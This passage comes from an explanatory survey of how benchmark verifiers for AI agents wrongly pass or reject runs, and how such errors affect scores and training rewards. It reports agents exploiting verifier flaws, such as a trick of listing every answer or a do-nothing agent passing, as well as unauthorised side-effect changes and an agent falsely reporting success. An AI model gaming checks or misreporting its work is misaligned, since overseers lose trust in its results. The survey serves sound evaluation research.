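| Program's test results | Assignments | Correct delivery from both saved states |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 33 | 32 |
| At least one error | 11 | 1 |

The one failure in the error-free group came from a program that accepted an incorrect result from both saved states. Programs with test errors withheld 17 results, 13 of them correct. All three cases in which an agent turned a correct state into a wrong one also involved these programs.

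One of those cases is a Linear task called Linear45:

1. The agent assigns the issues to the current Backend team, as the user asked.
2. The program rejects this correct result.
3. The agent receives the general message and moves two issues to the old team.
4. The program accepts the wrong result, and the system delivers it.

If an agent's correct work is rejected, the agent can only leave it alone or make it worse. If it keeps changing things, the process stops when the data meets the program's condition, even if that condition is wrong. A more detailed rejection message could add to the problem by specifying exactly which wrong change to make.

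For these agents, an instruction to check their own work was more useful than an unreliable verifier. In another test, they received no verdict and were told to keep checking the request and preserve valid work. From 22 checkpoints per model, Flash made 20 correct deliveries and Pro made 22, compared with 17 and 16 when a program controlled delivery.

The sample is small, and the comparison of 33 assignments with 11 is exploratory. The difference in correct delivery is 87.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 68.8 to 100. The researchers didn't assign test errors at random, so some tasks may have been harder for both the programs and the agents. Both models came from DeepSeek and had thinking turned off, and stronger models might respond differently to a false rejection.

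The tests also used the same starting data as the runs, so a strong link is unsurprising. But the author's choice of test data matters. Of the 44 assigned programs, 36 had passed every test on the source data, but three of those 36 made errors on the related data, and all three led to an incorrect or withheld result.

### Valid alternatives that authors miss

Hand-written checks also reject correct work, usually because the person writing them has one solution in mind. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks released in 2024, is a well-documented example. Its researchers spent more than 400 hours checking it before release, but still received about 300 reports of problems over the next 15 months. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the repairs. Some problems came from changes to live websites, and others from valid solutions nobody had foreseen.

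| Task | What the author missed |
|---|---|
| Join two CSV files | The instruction doesn't say what to do with the header rows, so several results are reasonable |
| Set the first two paragraphs to double spacing | The blank line between them can change too or stay as it is |
| Change the background in VS Code, a code editor | An extension can do it, although the author had marked the task as impossible |
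| Calculate values in a spreadsheet | A different formula can give the same result |

XLANG Lab mostly changed the evaluators rather than the tasks, to keep scores comparable. Some evaluators now give full marks for matching any of several reference solutions. Others ignore formatting that doesn't matter, such as a dollar sign in a currency field. Where an instruction was too vague, the researchers narrowed it, for example by requiring the agent to use only the built-in features of the image editor GIMP.

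Accepting more solutions brings the check closer to what the original user would accept. Narrowing the instruction adds a rule for the agent to follow, as ServiceNow's required answer formats do.

The repairs didn't catch everything. Epoch AI, a research group that later reviewed the benchmark, found serious errors in about 10% of tasks. In one, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the check also requires a time of 12PM on both days. In another, the user says the spreadsheet cells are too big and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit". The zoom level starts at 260%, and the check requires only that:

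zoom(*s*<sub>*T*</sub>) < zoom(*s*<sub>0</sub>)

This check compares the states before and after, but it passes an agent that zooms out to 10%, where the cells would be unreadable. The author also needs to set a lower limit and decide how much "a little bit" allows.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a later benchmark with much longer tasks, looks for checks that accept wrong solutions and checks that reject valid ones. In one of its examples, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but a check that tests only the places along the way could also accept a driving route. When a check rejects valid solutions and the researchers can't make it accept all of them, they tighten the instruction or remove the task.

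AI models often write verifiers with conditions that are too strict. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write verifiers for 222 tasks from other benchmarks. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. One verifier, for a task about cancelling a credit card, rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a read-only query of past disputes, which the bank's rules allowed. Another counted a customer's office products using a list of keywords that didn't include "headphones".

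Ning and colleagues found similar mistakes when they examined 149 false rejections from 22 programs:

| Cause | False rejections |
|---|---|
| The way the program represented values or ids | 109 |
| Other mistakes in identifying what the task referred to | 16 |
| A requirement to preserve something the user hadn't asked to keep | 9 |
| A valid alternative the program left out | 8 |
| An unnecessary exact match | 7 |

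Yin and colleagues recommend tracing every condition to the instruction, a tool description or an environment rule. An author who did this for the rental cars would find no support for 12PM.

### Changes that nobody asked for

Most instructions don't mention what the agent should leave alone. A user who asks for a new default address doesn't add "and don't delete my orders". Programmers call this the frame problem. *AutoFrame* (Rivera and Meyer, 2018) uses the example of depositing €100 in a bank account. Writing that the balance must rise by 100 is easy, but writing that the owner, the account number and the bank's address must stay the same is tedious, and somebody has to add another line whenever the software gets a new field.

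The usual solution is a frame clause, which lists everything an operation may change. For the deposit, the clause is `only balance`, so every other property must keep its old value. The second half of the Agent-Diff condition works the same way, so a change the author never thought of still fails the run.

A list of forbidden changes would be much weaker. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that authors often can't anticipate side effects, such as an extra item in the shopping basket.

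A strict frame clause also carries a risk, because websites change some data on their own. When a customer saves an address, the shop might update a "last active" time, add a line to a security log and queue a confirmation email. If the author forgets to allow one of these changes, the check will reject every correct run. Ignoring a whole table avoids this problem, but the check will then miss any damage there.

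Another method, used by *τ-bench* (2024), is to require the final database to be identical to a single reference copy, which catches extra changes without a frame clause. (Pysklo and colleagues describe τ-bench as checking only the target state, but its own paper requires the whole database to match.) The comparison works only if the task has one correct outcome, so τ-bench's instructions are written to guarantee that. In the shop example, the instruction would have to say whether to add an address or edit the old one.

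*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), a study of agents that work directly on databases, uses "canaries", records that must survive the run unless the task calls for changing them. In the shop, 3 Mill Lane could serve as a canary. Checking it would catch an agent that deletes every other address, but not one that changes the customer's phone number.

#### Damage that the final data doesn't show

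Comparing two states misses anything the agent did and then undid. It can also miss effects outside the database, such as an email to the wrong person. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore compares every change the agent makes with a list of permitted changes. If the user asks to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, the list permits cancelling that meeting but not the series.

In the study, 11 models attempted 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% also made a change that the user hadn't authorised. That figure includes ambiguous requests, such as forwarding an email when two have the same subject. For these tasks, the agent is supposed to ask a question first, and any change counts as a violation. Without these tasks, the figure is 4.1%.

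People can disagree about what a request permits. Three annotators who hadn't written the study reviewed a sample of changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes, and the majority matched the program's verdict on 72 of those. On some others, they reached no clear majority.

This method needs a record that shows which actions changed data. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) leaves its web agent out of a similar audit because a click that submits a form looks the same in the record as a click that opens a menu. For a web agent, the verifier needs the browser's network requests or the site's log. If an agent deleted 3 Mill Lane and then typed it in again, the address book would look right at the end, but the log would show both changes.

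## How often deterministic checks are wrong

How often a verifier is wrong depends on the agent as well as the verifier. A check that accepts only "Samantha Jones" works for an agent that always replies with the bare name, but it rejects correct answers from an agent that writes full sentences.

### Expert review of 1,302 runs

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) collected 1,302 runs on 351 tasks from five benchmarks: WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench, WorkArena and WorkArena++, which has longer tasks on WorkArena's office platform. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Six experts on web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning to decide whether each run had achieved its goal.

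The researchers set aside 196 runs for development and based their results on the other 1,106. The benchmarks' official rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9% on those runs. About one in six of the runs they passed had actually failed, and they rejected 44% of the successful runs. A few of the rules call a language model, as WebArena's `fuzzy_match` does, so these figures don't measure deterministic checks alone.

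The percentages in the table come from the paper, and the counts follow from them.

| Benchmark | Runs | Successful runs | Precision | Recall | False passes | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 310 | 119 | 79.0% | 53.8% | 17 | 55 |
| VisualWebArena | 276 | 79 | 85.2% | 58.2% | 8 | 33 |
| AssistantBench | 108 | 8 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 3 | 7 |
| WorkArena | 64 | 37 | 100.0% | 91.9% | 0 | 3 |
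| WorkArena++ | 348 | 52 | 83.3% | 38.5% | 4 | 32 |
| All | 1,106 | 295 | 83.8% | 55.9% | 32 | 130 |

In one WebArena task, the agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. One agent replied in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park. The check rejected this correct answer because it required the whole reply to be "Acadia National Park". A `must_include` check would have passed it.

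The rules did best on WorkArena, whose checks read the platform's stored records. Recall was much lower on WorkArena++, which uses the same platform but combines several subtasks into each task. This gives a check more chances to reject a correct run, but the experts may also have missed wrong details in these longer runs. AssistantBench had only eight successful runs, so its percentages are very uncertain.

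Lù and colleagues also tested 12 model judges on the same runs. The most precise, a GPT-4o judge that read the final page's accessibility tree, had an overall precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. The judges rejected fewer successful runs than the rules did, but a larger share of their passes were wrong. These judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, so the comparison doesn't cover the stronger judges of 2026.

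### How reliable the expert verdicts are

People also disagree about whether a run succeeded. When a second expert reviewed the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs, the two experts agreed on 89.3%. The official rules' verdicts matched the experts' on 238 of the 310 WebArena test runs, or 77%. Some of the 72 disagreements could be the experts' mistakes, especially where the result was in a database and the screenshots didn't show it clearly, although the experts could open the website when the screenshots weren't enough.

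The experts recorded side effects separately from success. A run that bought the right product and several irrelevant ones could therefore count as successful, and a verifier that passed it would be correct. The false-pass counts would probably be higher if success also required the agent to cause no side effects.

The choice of tasks affects the results too. For WebArena, Lù and colleagues sampled up to eight tasks for each combination of website and type of check, so rare combinations have more weight than they do in the full benchmark. The sample also has only 119 successful runs, so the 95% interval for WebArena's recall is wide, at roughly 45% to 63%. The real uncertainty is larger because the four agents attempted the same tasks.

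### Re-measurements in 2026

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that official checks had marked as failures, 93 from Lù and colleagues' collection and 57 from OSWorld. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model judged all 150 runs. Two groups of people then judged 104 of them, including every run for which the models gave different verdicts or causes of failure.

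The check rejected valid work in 16 runs (10.7%). In another seven (4.7%), the task was broken. One OSWorld task, for example, required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. In total, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%).

These percentages from Dong and colleagues are the share of rejected runs that had succeeded, whereas recall is the share of successful runs that passed. In the WebArena results above, 55 of the 229 runs that the rules rejected had succeeded. That means 24% of the rejections were wrong, but those 55 runs made up 46% of all successful runs.

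The two studies' results are close on the comparable measure, the share of rejections that were false. Dong and colleagues found that 5 of 23 WebArena rejections (22%) and 3 of 23 VisualWebArena rejections (13%) were false, compared with 24% and 15% in the earlier study. They found no false rejections among 24 from WorkArena, while the earlier study found about 10% across WorkArena and WorkArena++. At that rate, a random sample of 24 would contain no false rejections about 8% of the time, so the results don't clearly conflict.

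This agreement supports the original expert labels, but it is weak evidence about newer agents because the web runs were the same. The reviewers also found fewer false rejections without screenshots: GPT-5.5 found 8 instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. The sample can't reveal false passes because it contained only runs marked as failures.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 runs from four benchmarks in which agents call software tools rather than use a browser. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%). On τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, 8 of the 11 errors were false rejections and 3 were false passes.

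In one τ²-Bench task, a user wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked for the total cost of the others. The agent correctly answered $708, but the check required "1628", a total that included the reservations the user was cancelling. In another task, a user wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without processing the returns. The run passed because the expected database was the same as the starting one and no other check required the returns.

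### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues looked for flaws in the design of benchmarks and then tested how much those flaws could change a score. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist separates two conditions:

- **Task validity:** an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark sets out to measure.
- **Outcome validity:** the evaluator passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task.

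A perfect verifier gives outcome validity, but the task can still be a bad test. OSWorld's battery question lacks task validity because even a skilled agent can't answer it. The Maine question is a reasonable test, but its check lacks outcome validity because it rejects a correct answer. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven.

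In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it passes these tasks and scores 38%, while a GPT-4o agent that tried to help customers scored 35%. On the retail tasks, the do-nothing agent scored 6%.

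Zhu and colleagues give this as an example of poor task validity, because the agent passes without knowing any airline rules. It also shows poor outcome validity if a good outcome includes telling the customer why the change isn't possible.

For WebArena, the audit's highest estimate of the overstatement was 5.2%, which the paper's introduction attributes to string matching. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post about the audit, gives a range of 1.6–5.2% and calls it a "misestimation". The paper and the post use the same example, in which a model judge accepted an agent's answer that a walk and a drive would take 45 and 8 minutes, although the correct total was 63. The 5.2% figure therefore doesn't measure the errors of deterministic string checks alone.

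The audit also found that OSWorld's browser section underestimated one agent's performance by 28 percentage points. Of the section's 46 tasks, 13 had stopped working because live websites had changed their layouts, addresses or functions. For example, one check still looked for a class called `search-date` after the site had removed it.

### Why one study finds underestimation and the other overestimation

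Lù and colleagues counted both kinds of error in runs of ordinary agents. On WebArena, the 17 false passes raised the reported success rate by 5.5 percentage points and the 55 false rejections lowered it by 17.7. The reported rate was therefore 26.1%, compared with 38.4% by the experts' judgment. Counting only the false passes would have suggested an overestimate of 5.5 points, close to Zhu and colleagues' upper figure. The two studies used different methods, so the match may be a coincidence, but their findings are compatible.

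The agents also differed. Zhu and colleagues built some agents specifically to pass without doing the work. These agents have almost no correct runs for a check to reject, so any error in their scores is almost certainly an overestimate. A strict check has many more chances to reject correct work when the agent often succeeds.

### Correcting a reported success rate

The effect of both errors on a score follows from three quantities:

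- *p*, the true success rate;
- *r*, the recall;
- *f*, the false-pass rate, or the share of failed runs that the verifier passes.

Out of *N* runs, *pN* succeed and the verifier passes *rpN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* fail and the verifier passes *f*(1 − *p*)*N* of those. Adding the passes and dividing by *N* gives the observed success rate, *o*:

*o* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of 1,000 runs, and the checker has a recall of 56% and a false-pass rate of 5%. The checker passes 168 of the 300 successful runs and 35 of the 700 failed runs. The benchmark therefore reports 203 passes, or a success rate of about 20%.

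To recover the true rate, rewrite the formula as *o* = *f* + (*r* − *f*)*p* and solve for *p*:

*p* = (*o* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*), provided that *r* ≠ *f*

In the example, (0.203 − 0.05) / (0.56 − 0.05) = 0.30.

With these error rates, an agent that always failed would score 5% (*f*) and a perfect agent would score 56% (*r*). The observed and true success rates are equal when the true rate *p* = *f* / (1 − *r* + *f*), which is about 10% here. The benchmark overestimates agents below that level and underestimates those above it.

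The correction is sensitive to its inputs. For the same observed score, changing the example's false-pass rate from 5% to 2% would imply a true rate of 34%, while changing it to 8% would imply 26%. In the original example, the formula divides by 0.51, so an error of 2 points in the observed score becomes an error of about 4 points in the corrected rate.

The error rates must also come from similar agents and tasks. On WebArena, Lù and colleagues' results give a recall of 53.8% and a false-pass rate of 17 in 191, or 8.9%. If these rates are used to correct the 77.8% success rate that Chow and colleagues reported for their 2026 agent, the result is an impossible 153%. Chow and colleagues tested a different agent on different tasks, and they used the wording from WebArena-Verified, a revision that had reduced false rejections for ServiceNow's own agent.

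The false-pass rate depends on how an agent fails. If doing nothing counts as failure, τ-bench's airline verifier wrongly passes a do-nothing agent on 38% of tasks. The verifier would fail an agent that broke the rules on those tasks by changing non-refundable tickets, because the database would change.

### When errors reverse a ranking

If a check has the same recall (*r*) and false-pass rate (*f*) for two agents, its errors shrink the gap between their expected scores but don't change which agent is ahead, as long as *r* is greater than *f*. If the rates differ between the agents, the order can reverse. In this illustrative example, agent A writes full sentences and agent B gives short answers that match the references more often.

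| | True success rate | Recall | False-pass rate | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23.0% |
| Agent B | 33% | 80% | 5% | 29.8% |

Agent A completes more tasks, but the benchmark ranks agent B first. Running more tasks would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

Lù and colleagues' results include reversals like this. Each cell in the next table gives the success rate as judged by the experts, then the rate under the official rules. Llama 3.3 can't read images, so it has no VisualWebArena result.

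| Agent | WebArena | VisualWebArena | WorkArena++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% / 30.8% | 28.3% / 23.9% | 18.4% / 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% / 25.6% | 35.9% / 17.4% | 18.4% / 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% / 29.5% | 21.7% / 17.4% | 13.8% / 11.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% / 18.4% | – | 9.2% / 3.5% |

On WebArena, GPT-4o scored 9 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL when experts judged the results, but 4 points lower under the rules. On VisualWebArena, GPT-4o ranked above Claude according to the experts but below it under the rules. Some of these differences are small. The 4-point gap on WebArena comes from 20 passes for GPT-4o and 23 for Qwen2.5-VL, out of 78, and could easily be due to chance.

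The WorkArena++ sample is small, but it gives clearer evidence that recall can vary between agents. GPT-4o had 16 successful runs, but the rules passed only four of its runs, so recall was at most 25%. Qwen2.5-VL had 12 successful runs, and the rules passed ten of its runs. The rules made only four false passes on the whole benchmark, so at least six of those ten passes were correct and recall was at least 50%.

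Even if a check has the same error rates for every system, close rankings are unreliable. In BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, about 12% of a checked sample of reference queries were wrong. Zhu and colleagues calculated that, given these errors and sampling error, the first-place system could belong anywhere from 1st to 13th. Their calculation assumes that wrong references affect passes and failures equally, which may not be true.

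### When the verdict is a training reward

A common training method has a model attempt the same task several times, then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group.

Suppose an agent answers the Maine question eight times. Two replies contain only "Acadia National Park", two give the same answer in a sentence, and four name the wrong park. The check passes only the two bare answers. Training will make short replies more likely and discourage the correct sentences as strongly as the wrong answers. If no reply had been a bare answer, all eight would have scored 0, and the agent would have learned nothing from the correct ones.

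A false pass is often worse than a false rejection. If the form check passes an unsaved address, for example, an agent trained on that result learns a wrong action, whereas a false rejection withholds credit for a right one.

Developers can also train a model to imitate only the runs that pass. At the official rules' overall precision, about 16% of the training examples would be failed runs, and at their overall recall, 44% of the successful runs would be left out.

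Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled how training changes *b*, the probability that an attempt is wrong:

d*b*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *b*²(1 − *b*)², where *J* = *r* − *f*

*η* sets the speed of learning and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor other than *J* is positive when *b* is between 0 and 1, so the sign of *J* determines whether the agent improves. It improves if successful attempts pass the check more often than failed ones, which makes *J* positive, and gets worse if failed attempts pass more often. As long as *J* stays positive, check errors in this model slow learning but don't change its end result. Rad and colleagues saw the same change of direction when they trained a small model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards.

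*J* is also the divisor in the correction formula. For the official rules in Lù and colleagues' study, *J* is 0.559 − 0.039 = 0.52 overall, so on average the rules would be more likely to reward a success than a failure. But *J* is negative for some tasks, such as WebArena's two upvoting tasks, which check the wrong post. Training on them would teach the agent to choose that post.

Experiments with random errors are fairly encouraging. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems. For each group of attempts, they reversed all the test results with a set probability. At error rates up to 20%, the model's average score stayed within 1 percentage point of its score when trained without errors, though the 95% interval at 20% allows for a loss of up to 2.9 points. The score was 2 points lower at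 30% and fell substantially at 40% and above.

The pattern of errors also mattered. At an error rate of 10%, the best score averaged 0.891 when errors reversed the verdicts for whole groups of attempts and 0.864 when they reversed verdicts for individual attempts, compared with 0.900 without errors. Each setting had only a few training runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model was given a problem, so a correct solution that failed once would probably pass later. If a deterministic web verifier wrongly rejects or accepts a result, it does so every time. Its errors don't average out during training, and an agent can learn to exploit them.

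For example, suppose the verifier passes 56% of correct runs and 5% of failed runs, and all the false passes come from one trick that always passes, such as listing every possible answer. *J* starts at 0.51, which looks safe. But the trick earns a reward of 1 on average, while a correct run earns 0.56. Training will therefore favour the trick, and as the agent uses it more, the false-pass rate will rise from 5% towards 100%.

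## Testing, repairing and supplementing verifiers

A deterministic verifier repeats its mistakes on every run, so its author should look for them before anyone uses its verdicts for scores or training rewards. The author can test it like any other program, by putting the site into a known state, running the verifier and comparing its verdict with the correct one.

### Eight tests for the delivery address

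In each test below, the account starts with 8 Oak Road as the default address and 3 Mill Lane as a second address. The last column gives a verifier mistake that the test would expose.

| Test | What the test script does | Expected verdict | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known correct run | Adds 12 Elm Street as the default | Pass | The selector no longer finds the default card |
| Different correct run | Changes 8 Oak Road to 12 Elm Street, then opens the home page | Pass | The check requires an extra address or a particular final page |
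| No action | Opens the address book and stops | Fail | The check reads only the URL |
| Near miss | Adds 112 Elm Street as the default | Fail | The check accepts any text that contains "12 Elm Street" |
| Unsaved draft | Fills in the form correctly but never presses Save | Fail | The check reads the form controls |
| Wrong item | Adds 12 Elm Street, then makes 3 Mill Lane the default | Fail | The check looks for the street anywhere in the address book |
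| Delayed page | Adds 12 Elm Street as the default while the server takes 8 seconds to respond | Pass | The check gives up after 5 seconds |
| Unwanted side effect | Adds 12 Elm Street as the default and deletes 3 Mill Lane | Fail | The check reads only the final default address |

An author might fix the delayed-page test by accepting an address as soon as the page displays it. A ninth test would catch that mistake. In this test, the page shows 12 Elm Street immediately, but the server rejects it after 8 seconds, so the verifier should fail the run. Timing tests also need repeating. If a timing fault causes a wrong verdict 5% of the time, repeating the test 20 times raises the chance of catching it from 5% to 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

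The test script should use the site's own pages where it can. Writing records straight into the database is faster, but then the test and the verifier both rely on the author's assumption about how the shop stores a default address. If that assumption is wrong, the test will still pass.

The author can check the tests by deliberately putting a mistake into the verifier. For example, if the verifier is changed to accept any street containing "12 Elm Street", only the near miss will catch the fault, so that test is needed. *ComponentBench*'s negative cases serve the same purpose as the near miss. Repeating the tests with different starting data is also useful, because Ning and colleagues found verifiers with a value hard-coded from the original data.

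Passing all these tests doesn't show how often the verifier will be wrong. The author chose the cases, and agents will make other mistakes.

### How TimeWarp tests its answer checks

*TimeWarp* has 231 goals on an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. Each site comes in six versions, most of them modelled on past eras of web design. A goal keeps the same answer in every version, so one verifier can score it in all six.

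The verifiers read only the agent's final answer. After a purchase, the shop displays a confirmation code that depends on the product and the chosen option, and the agent has to report that code. An agent that also ordered something else could still pass by reporting only the right code.

Each verifier uses one or more of five matching rules, and the answer must satisfy every rule the task lists.

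| Rule | What the answer must do |
|---|---|
| `exact_match` | Equal the reference |
| `must_include` | Contain the required text, matched at word boundaries |
| `must_exclude` | Leave out the forbidden text |
| `number_match` | Give the right number, in digits or words, within a tolerance if the task allows one |
| `list_match` | Give the right items, in the right order if order matters |

These rules cover 229 of the 231 goals. String rules alone handle 156, number rules 39 and list rules 26. Another eight goals combine string rules with one of the other kinds. The remaining two goals need a subjective comparison, so a model judge scores them. Authors can list alternative answers or use a text pattern. A faulty rule produces an error instead of a score of 0.

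AI models wrote the verifiers, and the researchers reviewed any case that the process flagged. It worked like this:

1. A model drafts the rules from the goal, the reference answer and the site's content. It also writes three correct answers with different wording and formatting, and three realistic wrong ones.
2. Another model looks for answers that the rules wrongly accept or reject, and the rules are revised to deal with them.
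3. A program runs the verifier on the reference answer and the three correct answers, which must all pass, and on the three near misses, which must all fail.
4. The program also tries the reference answers to other tasks, which must fail.
5. A final audit of the whole set looks for common faults, such as rules that merely repeat words from the question.

In one task, the agent must count the sound bars that cost less than $150, and the correct answer is two. The verifier could be tested with a correct answer such as "There are 2" and a near miss such as "There are 3". The cross-task test, which uses answers to other questions, catches rules that are far too loose, but it can miss slightly loose ones because most of those answers are easy to reject. It also has to account for tasks that share an answer, since "Two" is also correct for a task about news articles on Richard Stallman.

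The process led to corrections in five reference answers. The annotating models marked 131 of the verifiers as high confidence, 97 as medium and three as low.

### Why agreement doesn't establish accuracy

*TimeWarp* compared the verifiers with a model judge, GPT-5.1, on runs by a "teacher" agent used to produce training data. The verifiers and the judge agreed 99.87% of the time.

This sounds more impressive than it is, because nearly all the runs were successful. The judge passed 98.57% of the teacher's runs, or 757 out of 768. A verifier that passed everything would therefore have agreed with it 98.57% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

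*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader passes a run. The always-pass verifier would have a *κ* of 0. If the comparison covered all 768 runs, *TimeWarp*'s verifiers disagreed with the judge once, which gives a *κ* of about 0.95. But 11 judged failures are too few to measure how well the verifiers reject wrong answers.

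Even perfect agreement between two graders wouldn't show that their verdicts were right. Suppose each is correct on 90% of runs. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of runs (0.9² + 0.1²). If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will agree on every run and still be wrong on 10%.

Both of *TimeWarp*'s graders compare the agent's reply with the same reference answer, so they can make the same mistakes. The teacher agent received the desired answer in advance, so its replies probably followed the reference more closely than an ordinary agent's would. That makes false rejections less likely to appear.

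Human review gives better evidence. The judge's verdicts matched a human reviewer's on 98.5% of 200 randomly chosen runs. An author could measure the verifier's accuracy the same way, by having people review its verdicts, with extra failed runs added so that the sample contains enough of them.

### OpenComputer's live tests and repairs

*OpenComputer* has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. For each application, an AI model writes a verifier module with commands that read the application's files, settings or databases. The model tests the module on the real application with positive and negative cases. The tests also cover missing arguments, files that don't exist and applications that aren't running. If a command fails, the model repairs it and tries again.

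These live tests still missed many mistakes. The researchers had a strong agent attempt 450 fairly simple tasks and saved the final state of each run. A model judge and the task's checker then separately assessed each requirement. They disagreed on at least one requirement in 159 tasks, and the researchers attributed 76 of these to errors in the checker. At least 17% of the tasks therefore had a faulty check, even though the modules had passed their own tests.

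For example, one agent had to import three images into the photo editor darktable, tag them all `batch_processed` and rate them. It did so, but the verifier marked four of the ten requirements as unmet. It looked for tag names in `library.db`, while the current version of darktable keeps them in `data.db`. The query failed with a missing-table error, and the verifier treated this as proof that the tags didn't exist. A correct-run test on this version of darktable, with a real tag, would have exposed the mistake.

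The repair procedure can change the verifier's code and documentation, but not the saved run, the task or the expected result, so it cannot fix a disagreement by changing what the agent had to do. It repaired 68 of the 76 faulty checks within three rounds, 47 of them in the first.

A repair counts as successful when the checker agrees with the model judge, so repairs could copy the judge's mistakes. Human labels on a separate set of 120 tasks suggest that they usually didn't. Agreement between people and the checkers rose from 85.2% to 94.1% after the repairs. The final checkers matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, while the model judge matched it on 95. But any mistake that the checker and the judge shared in the 450 runs would have gone unnoticed.

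After a repair, the developer should rerun the old tests as well as the one that failed, since a looser rule can start accepting wrong outcomes. The developer should also give the verifier a new version number and rescore old runs before comparing them with new ones.

### Two systems called VeriCUA

Two unrelated teams published systems called VeriCUA in October 2026. Both let an AI model inspect the result of a run instead of judging only a fixed set of screenshots. One relies mainly on rules about evidence, and the other on training a model to decide what to inspect.

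#### Fixed rules for a model's findings

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google and the University of Hong Kong. After the agent stops, a model explores the application and lists requirements. It then chooses how to check each one, for example by taking a screenshot, reading a file or querying a database. On a live machine, it can use only a fixed set of read commands.

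Each finding must cite a read that the system carried out. The system can use the agent's claim that it has finished to decide where to look, but not as proof. Fixed rules then combine the findings. On a live machine, one read of stored data is enough to confirm a requirement, but rejecting it requires two separate reads. The run passes if every mandatory requirement is confirmed and fails if any is rejected. Otherwise, the system abstains.

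The next table gives the false-pass rates on live machines, measured against the benchmarks' official evaluators. The model judge saw only the final screenshot. The generated program was a checking script that a model wrote for each task without first inspecting the application.

| Benchmark | Model judge | Generated program | VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
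| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

Abstaining helps keep these rates low, because a run without a verdict can't be a false pass, but it also lowers recall. With abstentions counted as failures, VeriCUA passed 88% of the successful runs on AndroidWorld, 71% on OSWorld and 60% on ScienceBoard.

Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of the 28 false passes on OSWorld to errors in the official evaluators, which wrongly rejected the agent's work. If they are right about all 18, the false-pass rate falls from 13.9% to about 5.5% (10 of 183).

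On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA reached a verdict on 45% of runs when it could use only the screen, and on 82% when it could also read files and databases. It gave three false passes in each case. In one run, the user had asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. The model judge and the generated program both passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store.

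The system did less well with recordings of web runs, where it couldn't inspect the site. On 715 WebArena runs, its verdicts matched the official ones 82.7% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the best of three other judges. In 23% of runs, the recording was inconclusive and the system fell back on a model's initial judgment.

It is also expensive. A WebArena recording took 150,000 to 208,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers charge for. An AndroidWorld check took about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for the generated program.

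#### A trained judge that decides when to look

The other system, described in *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), has two models. The Judge reads the task, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots, then writes a few criteria. It sends any criteria it can't resolve to the Probe, which operates the live page or application and returns new screenshots. The Probe can do this twice, with up to 15 steps each time.

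The researchers trained only the Judge, on desktop tasks from OSWorld. They rewarded it as follows:

| Final verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

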